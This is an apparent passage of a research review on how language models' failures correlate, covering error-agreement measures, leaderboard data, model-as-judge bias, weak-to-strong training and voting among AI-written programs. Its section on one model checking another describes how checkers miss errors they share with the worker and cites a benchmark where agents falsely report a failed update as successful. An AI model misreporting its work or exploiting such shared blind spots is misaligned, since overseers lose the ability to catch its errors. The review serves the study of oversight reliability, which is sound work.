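Each pair is the worst on a different measure. The models in pair 1 fail together most often, mainly because both make many mistakes. Those in pair 2 make fewer, but they fail together five times as often as they would if their failures were independent, compared with 1.3 times for pair 1 and twice for pair 3. The models in pair 3 rarely fail together, but when they do, they nearly always give the same wrong answer.

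Eckhardt and Lee's model and Littlewood and Miller's both describe the joint failure rate. Their variance and covariance terms correspond to the numerator of the correlation formula. Neither theory covers whether the wrong answers match. Two language models could fail on exactly the same questions without ever giving the same wrong answer, or fail independently and still give the same answer on the few questions that both get wrong.

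The correlation is useful for comparing pairs with different accuracies, but its maximum is below 1 when one model is much better than the other. If one model fails on 30% of questions and the other on 3%, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.27, even if the first model fails on every question the second gets wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, put right and wrong answers into a single measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It has the same formula as error consistency, the measure for image classifiers, but counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts differently from one that is 99% sure. The observed agreement is the chance that two answers drawn from these probabilities match, averaged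 over the questions. The expected agreement is

p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1/(k − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and k is the number of options. This is how often the models would agree if every question were equally hard and every wrong option equally tempting.

If the invented models put all their probability on one option, CAPA is 0.10 for pair 1, 0.33 for pair 2 and 0.13 for pair 3, which ranks the pairs in yet another order. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers, whereas redundancy matters when something goes wrong. They instead measure how often both models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. That share is 10% for pairs 1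 and 3 and 17% for pair 2.

### What the two leaderboards show

Kim and colleagues used data from two leaderboards. On HuggingFace's, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. On Stanford's Helm, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% of the time on Helm. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 12.7% of the time on HuggingFace and one third of the time on Helm. Every pair on HuggingFace agreed more often than that, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

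Many of the HuggingFace models are adaptations of the same few base models, but this explains only part of their agreement. Kim and colleagues ran a regression that predicts each pair's agreement from whether the models share a company or base architecture, how accurate they are and, on HuggingFace, how large they are. For a HuggingFace pair with different companies, different architectures and otherwise average features, it predicts about 40% agreement, which is about three times what random choice would produce. Sharing a company or architecture adds several percentage points.

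On Helm, accuracy had a large effect on agreement. The regression gives 60% agreement for two unrelated models of average accuracy, 74% if both are one standard deviation better and 52% if both are one standard deviation worse. On HuggingFace, the figures are 40%, 45% and 39%. Agreement there is lowest, at about 38%, between a strong model and a weak one, so similar accuracy seems to matter as well as high accuracy.

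(The regression treats the 60,726 HuggingFace pairs as separate observations, although each model belongs to 348 of them. The published margins of error are therefore probably too narrow. Tieman and Markou avoid this problem by resampling whole models instead of pairs.)

These figures don't include the joint failure rate, but they allow a rough estimate of it. Kim and colleagues repeated the regression for agreement on all questions and for agreement on questions that at least one model got wrong. For an average unrelated pair on Helm, the three agreement rates are 69% overall, 24% where at least one model is wrong and 60% where both are wrong. These rates imply that at least one model fails on about 41% of the questions and both fail on about 16%. Each model then fails on about 29%, so the joint failure rate is about twice the 8% expected if the models failed independently.

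The same calculation for HuggingFace gives a joint failure rate of about 41%, compared with 29% under independence. The correlation is about 0.40 on Helm and 0.45 on HuggingFace. These figures are estimates from averages over many pairs, but they show that agreement on errors can be misleading on its own. HuggingFace pairs agree less often than Helm pairs when both models are wrong, at least partly because most of their questions have nine wrong options instead of three, but they fail together much more often.

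Differences in difficulty could explain the excess on both leaderboards, so it isn't evidence of a shared cause.

### Measurements on newer models

Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models from a HuggingFace leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores. Similarity was only slightly greater on harder questions, and Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder. That doesn't rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, which depends on how much difficulty varies between questions, not on its average level.

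In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether models from different companies make the same confident errors. Ding compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each. Each model answered every question many times, and Ding used its most frequent answer.

| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | p-value |
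|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 46 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 46 | 10 of 14 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 of 46 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The expected rates come from shuffling the wrong answers between questions while keeping fixed the number of times each model chose each letter. When a model answered one of these questions repeatedly, its answers mostly agreed, so a user who took consistency as a sign of confidence would have trusted many of the shared errors. But each comparison uses at most 15 questions, the result for Opus could be chance, and Ding calls the check exploratory.

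The counts also show roughly how often the models failed on the same questions. GPT-4.1 got about half of such questions wrong, Sonnet 37% and Opus 42%. If their failures were independent, GPT-4.1 would share about nine with Sonnet and ten with Opus. It actually shared 14 with Sonnet and 12 with Opus. This small sample therefore gives little sign that GPT-4.1 and Opus fail on the same questions more often than chance would predict.

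In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested more recent models from three different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model had to choose the better of two responses to a prompt, with a reference label as the correct answer. Because there were only two choices, any two models that were both wrong on a prompt had chosen the same response.

On 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for this task, the three models were right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68. Two of them made the same error on about 20 of the 400 pairs, 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Five smaller open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

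High accuracy doesn't fully explain the correlation. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, about safety, the three models were right only 71% of the time, and the correlation was still 0.60.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, which they estimated from the failures of the open-weight models. On RewardBench, the average correlation among six leading models (these three and three Gemini models from Google) barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. This is only weak evidence of a shared cause, because the errors of the leading models and the open-weight models had a correlation of just 0.07, so one group's failures are a poor guide to which items are hard for the other. The leading models may have their own difficulty function, which the adjustment would have missed.

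In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), an exception to the general pattern, better models were less alike. The deviation scores of the two best models, a Claude model and a Gemini model, had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models had correlations averaging 0.90. These scores measure how far a response deviated, not whether it was right, so they are hard to compare with the other results.

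### Tempting options and wrong answer keys

The random rates that Kim and colleagues used assume that all wrong options are equally attractive. Test writers try to make wrong options tempting, but some options end up more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the errors, another 20% and the last 10%, two models choosing independently will agree on 54% of their joint errors (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). That is close to the 60% on Helm. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and also attributes this to an attractive wrong option.

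Tieman and Markou allowed for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question would match. Same-answer errors were still more common than expected, with an average excess of about 0.14 on a scale from zero (chance) to one (the maximum). But the expected rate also assumes that the two models fail independently, so differences in difficulty between questions could produce this excess even if the models shared nothing else. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines the models' tendency to fail on the same questions with their tendency to choose the same wrong answer.

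When two models choose the same wrong option, a majority vote goes wrong regardless of why they chose it. But the reason matters for predicting what will happen in use, where most prompts are not multiple-choice questions.

Preferences for particular letters may also lead models to agree, but they do not explain the excess in the table, because Ding's expected rates already allow for each model's preferences. Ding found that GPT-4.1 chose option D only about 15% of the time, even when the options were shuffled, compared with 25% for an even spread. If two models never chose D, and both answered incorrectly on a question where D was also wrong, their probability of agreeing by chance would be one half instead of one third.

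Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model was right with the options in every position, the remaining excess was marginal and was linked to that same model and to two pairs of near-duplicates. This is roughly what we would expect if question difficulty and model skill explained most shared failures, although a test with 24 models could miss a weak shared cause.

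Multiple-choice tests can also hide joint failures. Two models that don't know the answer to a question will usually both fail if it is open-ended, but if they guess at random among four options, both fail only 56% of the time.

Language models also share errors on questions that don't offer a choice of answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors in single answers from two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Across four data sets, the correlation between different models ranged from 0.37 to 0.60. These are correlations between the sizes of errors, so they show that the models tend to overestimate or underestimate the same quantities.

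*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) looks at models that sort documents into categories. In one data set, the overlap between two models' errors averaged 0.52, where 1 means that both mislabelled the same documents. RoBERTa, an older type of language model, made different predictions, so some documents that were hard for the newer models were not hard for RoBERTa.

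Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem. One of Ding's 46 questions has B as its official answer, but all four models answered D. The models may share a misconception, or the key may be wrong, in which case four correct answers count as a shared error.

A few errors in the answer key can make good models look much more alike in their mistakes than poor ones. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and that the models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. If two models actually get 40% of questions wrong, they give the same answer on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong, close to the one third expected by chance. If they actually get 5% wrong, that figure is 89%. The apparent correlation between failures is 0.03 for the poor pair and 0.35 for the good pair. The good models make few real mistakes, so the wrong keys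 account for nearly all of the failures they seem to share.

Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models make more similar errors. These invented figures reproduce that trend, but they do not show that wrong answer keys caused it. Testing that would require checking the questions that the best models all fail.

Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by randomly flipping between 1% and 10% of the reference labels. The average correlation stayed between 0.208 and 0.226. But this test used the open-weight judges, which were right only 63% of the time, and a few bad labels make little difference for models that inaccurate. For the three leading models on RewardBench, wrong labels on about 5% of the pairs would be enough to produce the whole correlation of 0.56.

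Two other results suggest that wrong labels are only part of the explanation. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the leading models' errors should have a correlation of about 0.12 with the open-weight models' errors, but Hossain and colleagues measured only 0.07. On the safety dataset, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to explain the result fully, which seems too many to be simple mistakes. The labels record preferences, though, so the leading models might share a standard for good responses that differs from the labellers'.

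### When one model checks another

When one model does the work and another accepts or rejects it, an error gets through if the worker fails and the checker accepts the result. Let w(x) be the probability that the worker fails on demand x, and a(x) the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer to it. If the models are independent once the demand is fixed,

P(an error gets through) = E[w a] = E[w] E[a] + Cov(w, a).

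This is Littlewood and Miller's formula, with the checker's acceptance of a wrong answer in place of a second version's failure. Suppose one demand in ten is hard. The worker fails on 5% of easy demands and 55% of hard ones, and the checker accepts 15% of wrong answers to easy demands and 65% of wrong answers to hard ones. The worker then fails on 10% of all demands, and the checker's acceptance rate, averaged over all demands, is 20%. Multiplying these gives 2%, but errors get through on 4.25% of demands, because the checker accepts wrong answers most often on the hard demands, where the worker also fails most often.

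The simplest checker answers the question itself and accepts the worker's answer if the two match. A wrong answer then gets through only if both models make the same error. For the average unrelated pair on Helm, the rates above imply that this happens on about 10% of questions. The worker fails on about 29%, so the check misses roughly a third of its errors. If the models failed independently and their wrong answers were evenly spread, the check would miss about a tenth. On HuggingFace it misses about 30%, compared with 7% if failures were independent.

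This kind of checker would also reject correct answers to about 12% of the questions on Helm, because the worker is right and the checker is wrong on those questions.

Kim and colleagues used the same arrangement to study models as judges. They took the most accurate model from each company or architecture and treated its answers as the answer key for all the others. They then compared each model's score under this key with its true accuracy. The difference, which they call accuracy inflation, is

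P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(the model is right and the judge is wrong).

The first term is undeserved credit, and the second is deserved credit that the judge withholds. Suppose the judge gets 20% of four-option questions wrong and the model 40%. If their failures are independent and their wrong answers evenly spread, the first term is 2.7% and the second 12%, so the model's score is about nine points too low. If instead both fail on 17% of the questions and give the same wrong answer to 70% of those, the score is about nine points too high. The judge's mistakes therefore raise a weaker model's score only if the model makes enough of the same mistakes.

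Judges inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same company or family. They also underrated stronger models, which can't get credit for right answers to questions the judge gets wrong. Rankings based on a judge's scores could therefore understate the gap between weak and strong models, and might place models from the judge's own company or family too high. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers.

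A real judge usually reads an answer before deciding whether it is right, and it may recognise a good answer it could not have produced. Goel and colleagues tested this more realistic setup with nine judges and 39 models. The models answered 8,707 questions in their own words, and the judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the official one. The models and judges also answered the same questions as multiple choice, and Goel and colleagues used those answers to calculate accuracy and CAPA scores.

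Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between mark and similarity averaged 0.84, but much of that arose because better models both earn higher marks and resemble the judges more. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges and tended to be higher for smaller ones.

In one case, a 72-billion-parameter judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order. The judge was also lenient. If neither model was more accurate without options than with them, the judge must have accepted at least half of the small Qwen model's wrong answers and at least about a third of the Llama model's.

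Goel and colleagues found a related effect when developers use one model to train another. In *weak-to-strong training*, a small model labels examples and developers train a larger one on those labels. The experiment covered 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The small models had already learned the tasks and were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the larger models before this training. After training on the small models' labels, the larger models outperformed them, reaching 82.5%. Training on correct labels would have raised that to 86.3%.

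The larger models, which were the students, improved more when their errors differed from their teachers'. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy. One likely reason is that a student that already makes its teacher's mistakes will not correct them, just as a checker will not notice an error it would make itself. The students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that their teachers got wrong but a larger model trained on correct labels got right.

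They were also right on 42.2% of the questions where only the teacher had been right. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the teacher passed on, though a second training run on correct labels might also have produced some of those right answers by chance. They also say that none of their results establishes causation. Establishing it would require making one model less similar to another without making it worse, and nobody yet has a good way to do this.

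*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical argument about a model that receives an answer from another source and may adopt it. Among sources with the same error rate, the hardest to check is one whose errors are all the wrong answer the model already finds most plausible, and the easiest is one whose errors are the answers the model finds least plausible. A checker's usefulness therefore depends on whose work it checks, and the results of testing it with one worker may not hold for another.

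Checkers can do better when they have evidence beyond their own knowledge. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 computer tasks in which reports from other AI agents conflicted with each other or with the facts. In one example, an agent reports that a software update has succeeded, while a monitoring screen shows that it is failing. Weaker models tended to follow the false report, while stronger ones opened the screenshots to check. A checker that consults such evidence can catch an error that it would have made itself from memory.

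GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, met all the requirements in only 28.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did so in about 25%. Each task required the model to fix the problem as well as find it, so a model could find the problem and still fail. The instructions also warned the models that there was a contradiction, a warning a checker would not normally get. Lai and colleagues report how often each model succeeded, but not whether the same false reports misled several models.

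## Which differences between models reduce shared failures

Littlewood and Miller's model gives a reason to build versions by different methods, but it can't show which differences matter. Someone who combines AI models can vary the programming language, the prompt, the model or the supplier, and a model developer can also vary the training data. In 2026, two research groups tested several of these choices on programs written by language models.

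### The Knight–Leveson program, written by AI

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment almost exactly. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which used 23 models in total, and asked for a version in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test. They then ran these programs on a million random demands, using the original definition of failure.

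Twenty-seven versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 demands, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the tenfold excess in the original experiment, but one poor version, with 10,469 failures, accounts for about three quarters of the expected 115.

The published totals also reveal how concentrated the shared failures were. They fit together only if 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 demands and two others shared ten more. The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in line, the circle through them is enormous, although a much smaller one would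 cover them. (Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation suits some borderline comparisons of angles better than it suits this mistake.)

Changing the language did not help. Two versions failed on exactly the same demands in 10.6% of pairs with different languages and 10.9% of pairs with the same language. Changing the agent seemed to help more, but much of the apparent benefit came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, being better than the others. The rate was 9.6% for pairs from different agents and 15.4% for pairs from the same agent. None of the eleven Codex programs failed, and without them the rates are 17.4% and 20.5%.

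A majority vote of three versions failed on an average of 131 demands in a million, compared with 387 for a single version. This is a threefold improvement, compared with nineteenfold for Knight and Leveson's programs. Most of the improvement came from outvoting mistakes that only one version made. On the 419 shared demands, a single version failed 37.5% of the time and a vote still failed 31%. Ron and colleagues consider their results the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. But they tested only one specification, and a user who had chosen Codex would have had no failures even without voting.

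### Measuring overlap across 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used many more problems. It tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The three prompt styles were a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination of model, problem, language and prompt style produced five programs, for a total of about 200,000.

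Each program first had to pass three basic tests, and about 41% failed. The rest were then run on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows.

Suppose that program i fails Fᵢ of the T tests and program j fails Fⱼ. If the failures of each fall on the tests at random, the expected number of tests that both fail is

E = FᵢFⱼ / T.

Nogueira and colleagues compare this with the observed number, O, and divide the difference by its standard deviation under independence:

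Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1)).

Two programs that independently fail four and three of ten tests would share 1.2 failures on average. If they share all three, Z, the number of standard deviations above that average, is about 2.4. A Z of zero would mean independence. Z averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The overlap was significantly greater than chance for about 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases.

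Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on edge cases. This is probably true, but the two averages exaggerate the difference because Z also depends on the number of tests, T. Z equals the correlation between the two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1). With ten tests, Z cannot exceed 3, even if two programs fail on exactly the same tests. The averages correspond to correlations of roughly 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.77 for edge cases.

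Neither figure measures shared causes alone, because the formula for E treats every test as equally hard. Slow programs from any source will fail a test with a huge input, and this is enough to make their failures overlap, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge the problem and separate the edge cases partly for this reason, but difficulty can still vary within each group of tests.

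Comparing pairs is more informative, since any difficulty common to all the models affects every pair. On ordinary tests, Z was 0.36 lower for pairs of programs from different models than for pairs from the same model, while changing the prompt lowered it by only 0.03. On edge cases, the gap between same-model and different-model pairs was 0.78. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, using a second model reduced the covariance but left it well above zero.

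### How much of the possible gain a vote achieves

To find out what this overlap costs, Nogueira and colleagues simulated majority votes. They counted a program or a vote as correct only if it passed every test for a problem, and defined reliability as the share of cases in which this happened. *Redundancy effectiveness* is then

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

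A value of 1 means that voting brought the whole improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and zero means that it brought none.

If three programs each fail one of ten tests, none passes all ten, so their average reliability on the full set is zero. If their failures were independent, a majority would pass any given test with probability 0.972 and all ten with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. The vote passes every test when the three failures fall on different tests, but when two fall on the same test, the vote fails that test and does no better than a single program.

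Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88. Three versions reached 0.90 and five reached 0.91, which was 43% and 44% of the gain available under independence. (The 0.88 is hard to reconcile with another count, according to which only about 68% of the programs that survived the basic tests passed all the others. The calculation may have left out the edge cases.)

The next table compares votes in which at least two versions differ in some respect with votes in which all the versions are the same in that respect.

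| What the versions share or vary | Three versions, same | Three versions, different | Five versions, same | Five versions, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The choice of model matters most. With three versions, each of the twelve models benefited more from being combined with other models than with more of its own programs. Language and prompt also had statistically significant effects, but much smaller ones.

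The "different" columns are all 0.44 because a group drawn at random nearly always contains more than one model, language and prompt. The table therefore measures how much is lost by keeping one of these the same while the others vary. It can't show how much one would gain by varying only the language, for example, while keeping the model and prompt the same.

High effectiveness doesn't guarantee a reliable system either. Votes among three versions from the same model were right slightly more often than mixed votes (0.92 compared with 0.90), because the basic tests had let through more programs from the strong models. The most reliable mixed pair, GPT-4.1-mini and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A vote needs a majority of correct versions, so adding a weaker model can do more harm by outvoting a strong one than good by making different mistakes.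 Five versions from two weak models, Ministral-3 and a small Qwen model, did worse together than the average one did alone.

### Programs that look different

Engineers may not be able to judge diversity by reading the programs. Nogueira and colleagues measured code similarity with CodeBLEU, a score that combines wording, grammatical structure and the way data move through a program. Python programs were the least alike, with an average score of 0.41, compared with 0.58 for C++, yet pairs of Python programs overlapped more in their failures than pairs in any other language. Asking for an unconventional solution made little difference to either the code or the failures.

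Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems by hand. They chose most of these problems because failures overlapped unusually often or unusually rarely.

The common fault was easy to see where overlap was high. In one problem, many programs repeated a step K times when a single calculation would have been enough, so they ran out of time on large inputs. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models produced none. In another problem, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory in the wrong place.

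Even where overlap was low, the programs often reflected the same misunderstanding. In one problem, the task was to find which values on a grid are connected. The 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Which inputs they got wrong depended on the shortcut they used.

Programs with the same misunderstanding can still outvote each other's errors if they fail on different tests, so Nogueira and colleagues seem to go too far in calling such diversity an illusion. Four of the Knight–Leveson programs, for example, compared cosines instead of angles but rarely failed together. This diversity may not last if the inputs change, since more grids of an awkward shape could make all the programs fail at once.

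### Which problems and models the experiment left out

The original collection contained 1,651 problems. Nogueira and colleagues removed 824 as too hard and 342 as too easy, judging by how programs from other AI runs had performed. They also removed 255 problems with short reference solutions and six with more than one valid output.

These exclusions make sense for a study of differences between programs, since a problem that every program solves, or that every program fails, provides no information about those differences. But all the models in a pool are most likely to fail together on the hardest problems. Z also compares failures only within one problem, so it does not account for some problems being harder than others for every model. Over a realistic mix of tasks, failures would probably depend on each other more than the averages suggest.

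The largest commercial models were also missing, partly because of their cost, so the results may not hold for the most powerful ones. The twelve models ranged from a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to much larger ones, such as GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, and DeepSeek-V3.2. Ron and colleagues included more advanced commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but they had only one program per combination of agent, model and language, so they could not measure how much a single model's output varies.

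### New samples, suppliers and training data

The easiest change is to ask the same model again. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, two answers from one model varied almost independently around that model's usual answer to the question, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. Better sampling could therefore remove almost no further dependence. This left any error in the usual answer itself, which repetition cannot remove.

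Sampling can still make a model's errors on different questions dependent. Ali found no groups of related errors when a model's answers were drawn separately, but found them when the model answered a whole benchmark with one random seed or one set of worked examples in the prompt. This is a case of Littlewood and Miller's result for one program on two demands, where a shared choice links the failures. An unlucky set of examples could spoil many answers in one run, which is a reason to change the examples between questions.

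The evidence is mixed on whether buying from another supplier reduces shared failures. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same company, and also between models of similar size. But among the fifteen small models that made numerical estimates, models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families. Which company made a model seems to be at best a rough guide to how it will fail.

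The clearest evidence on training comes from image classifiers. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared a standard classifier, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it in increasingly important ways. Some differed only in their random starting point, while others had different training settings, or a different architecture, training objective or data set. All the models in the main comparison were 74% to 78% accurate, so a better result could not simply reflect a more accurate model.

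Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues counted the images that exactly one of the two models got right. If this share is D, and the models fail on shares pA and pB of the images, then

P(both fail) = (pA + pB − D) / 2.

At a fixed accuracy, a higher D therefore means fewer joint failures. D was lowest when models differed in their starting point for training, and it was progressively higher for differences in settings, architecture, training objective and data set. Of the models paired with ResNet-50, ALIGN, which was trained on images and their captions, differed from it most. ResNet-50 was right on 76.5% of images and ALIGN on 75.5%, but their combined accuracy was 83.4%.

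The models also had different strengths. A model called CLIP, trained on images and text from the web, did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. This is the kind of difference that Littlewood and Miller had in mind, where demands that are hard for one method are easier for another. Even weaker models could help if their training was different enough. Adding several models, none better than 77.4%, to one with 82.9% accuracy raised the combined accuracy to as much as 86.7%. (These ensembles combined the models' confidence in their answers, so a confident model could prevail without a majority.)

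This doesn't prove that new data alone would be enough, because the pairs with the least overlap tended to differ in both data and training objective, and the two effects are hard to separate. Training each model on a subset of the same data seems to be less useful. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite work by Nixon and colleagues in which an ensemble of networks trained on subsets of the data was no more accurate than one network trained on all of it. Each network had less data to learn from, and the differences between the networks were apparently too small to compensate.

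Comparable evidence for language models is scarce. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test of 150 models, trained on 25 mixtures of data, using hostile prompts. The correlation between models' weaknesses was only 0.032 higher for pairs trained on the same mixture than for pairs trained on different ones. This result might not hold for ordinary failures.

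### Predicting shared errors from how models write

Users of commercial models usually can't find out what data the models were trained on, so Tieman and Markou looked for a substitute for this information in the text that models produce. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, then tested whether differences between the models' answers predicted shared errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.

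Their measure uses file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its regularities, so if two texts have regularities in common, compressing them together saves extra space. Let C(x) be the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) the compressed length of x followed by y. The *normalised compression distance* is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

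If two texts each compress to 400 bytes and the pair compresses to 500, the distance is 0.25. If the pair compresses to 800 bytes, the texts share nothing the compressor can use, and the distance is 1.

This distance also depends on which characters each model uses, regardless of order. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the new distances did not predict. They call the result *inferred generative-process diversity*. Despite its name, it compares patterns in the output, not how the models arrive at their answers.

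For each of the 703 pairs of models, they then compared this diversity with how much more often the two models gave the same wrong answer than chance would predict. After adjustment for accuracy and for differences in meaning between the answers, pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer errors, with an average correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but on six the interval included zero.

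Differences in meaning did not predict shared errors after adjustment for accuracy (−0.019). The unadjusted compression distance was misleading because larger distances went with slightly more shared errors.

A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs, so diversity would be a poor way to choose between two particular models. The average excess of shared errors fell from 0.167 in the least diverse fifth of pairs to 0.086 in the most diverse fifth.

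The result is also sensitive to how Tieman and Markou adjusted for accuracy. The excess of shared errors still includes the effect of difficulty, which depends on how accurate the two models are, so they adjusted for the models' ranks in accuracy. In an appendix, they report that, without the adjustment for meaning, the correlation is −0.143 with ranks but only −0.026 if accuracy is assumed to have a linear effect. They argue that ranks fit the data better. Still, a result this sensitive needs confirmation, preferably by building ensembles from the most diverse pairs and measuring their failures, which Tieman and Markou leave to future work.

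### Do stronger models fail more alike?

On multiple-choice questions, Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Nogueira et al. report the opposite for programs. Their lowest average Z, 0.80, was between GPT-OSS, the strongest of the twelve models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The highest they mention, 2.40, was between two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

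One reason is that Z depends only on whether two programs fail on the same tests, whereas Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. Suppose two weak models each fail on 40% of questions and fail together on 30%, and their wrong answers match on 40% of those shared failures. Two strong models each fail on 10% and fail together on 2%, and their wrong answers match on 70% of those. The strong pair then has a lower correlation between failures than the weak pair (0.11 versus 0.58) but higher agreement on errors (70% versus 40%).

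This can't be the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues' measure reflects both kinds of similarity. Hossain and colleagues also found that failures were more correlated among three leading models than among five smaller ones. The models in that comparison had only two options to choose from, so any two that failed had to give the same wrong answer.

Z also depends on which models are paired. Nogueira and colleagues compared each strong model with all the others, most of which were weaker, and Z tends to be low for unequal pairs. If a strong program fails one of ten tests and a weak program fails that test and four others, every failure of the strong program is shared, but Z is only 1. If both failed only that test, Z would be 3. The formula adjusts the expected overlap for how many tests each program fails, but the highest possible Z still depends on how similar those two counts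 are. Pairs of strong models had only moderate redundancy effectiveness, which also suggests that strong models are less distinctive when compared with each other. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, Kim and colleagues likewise found the least agreement between a strong model and a weak one.

The tasks may explain the remaining difference. Many of the weak models' programs failed through simple faults, such as running out of time, which the strongest models avoided. Removing a common fault leaves more varied failures. On a multiple-choice test, by contrast, a better model stops guessing at random, and its remaining errors may be concentrated in tempting wrong options and questions with a wrong answer key. Nogueira and colleagues checked their tests against human-written solutions, which should make wrong keys rarer. They had also already removed the hardest problems, on which strong models might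 have failed together.

These results are therefore compatible, but they don't establish whether two of the best models will fail together more or less often than two ordinary ones on a new task. Nogueira and colleagues have published their programs and tests, so researchers could rerun them and record the wrong outputs to see whether the strong models' programs give the same wrong answer when they fail together.

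## Voting and selection in larger pools: the failures that remain

A developer can't learn from measurements on pairs of models what happens when ten or fifty models answer the same question. The larger the pool, the more likely it is that at least one model is right. But there may still be questions that every model gets wrong, and on those no method of choosing among the answers can help.

### The all-wrong rate as a ceiling

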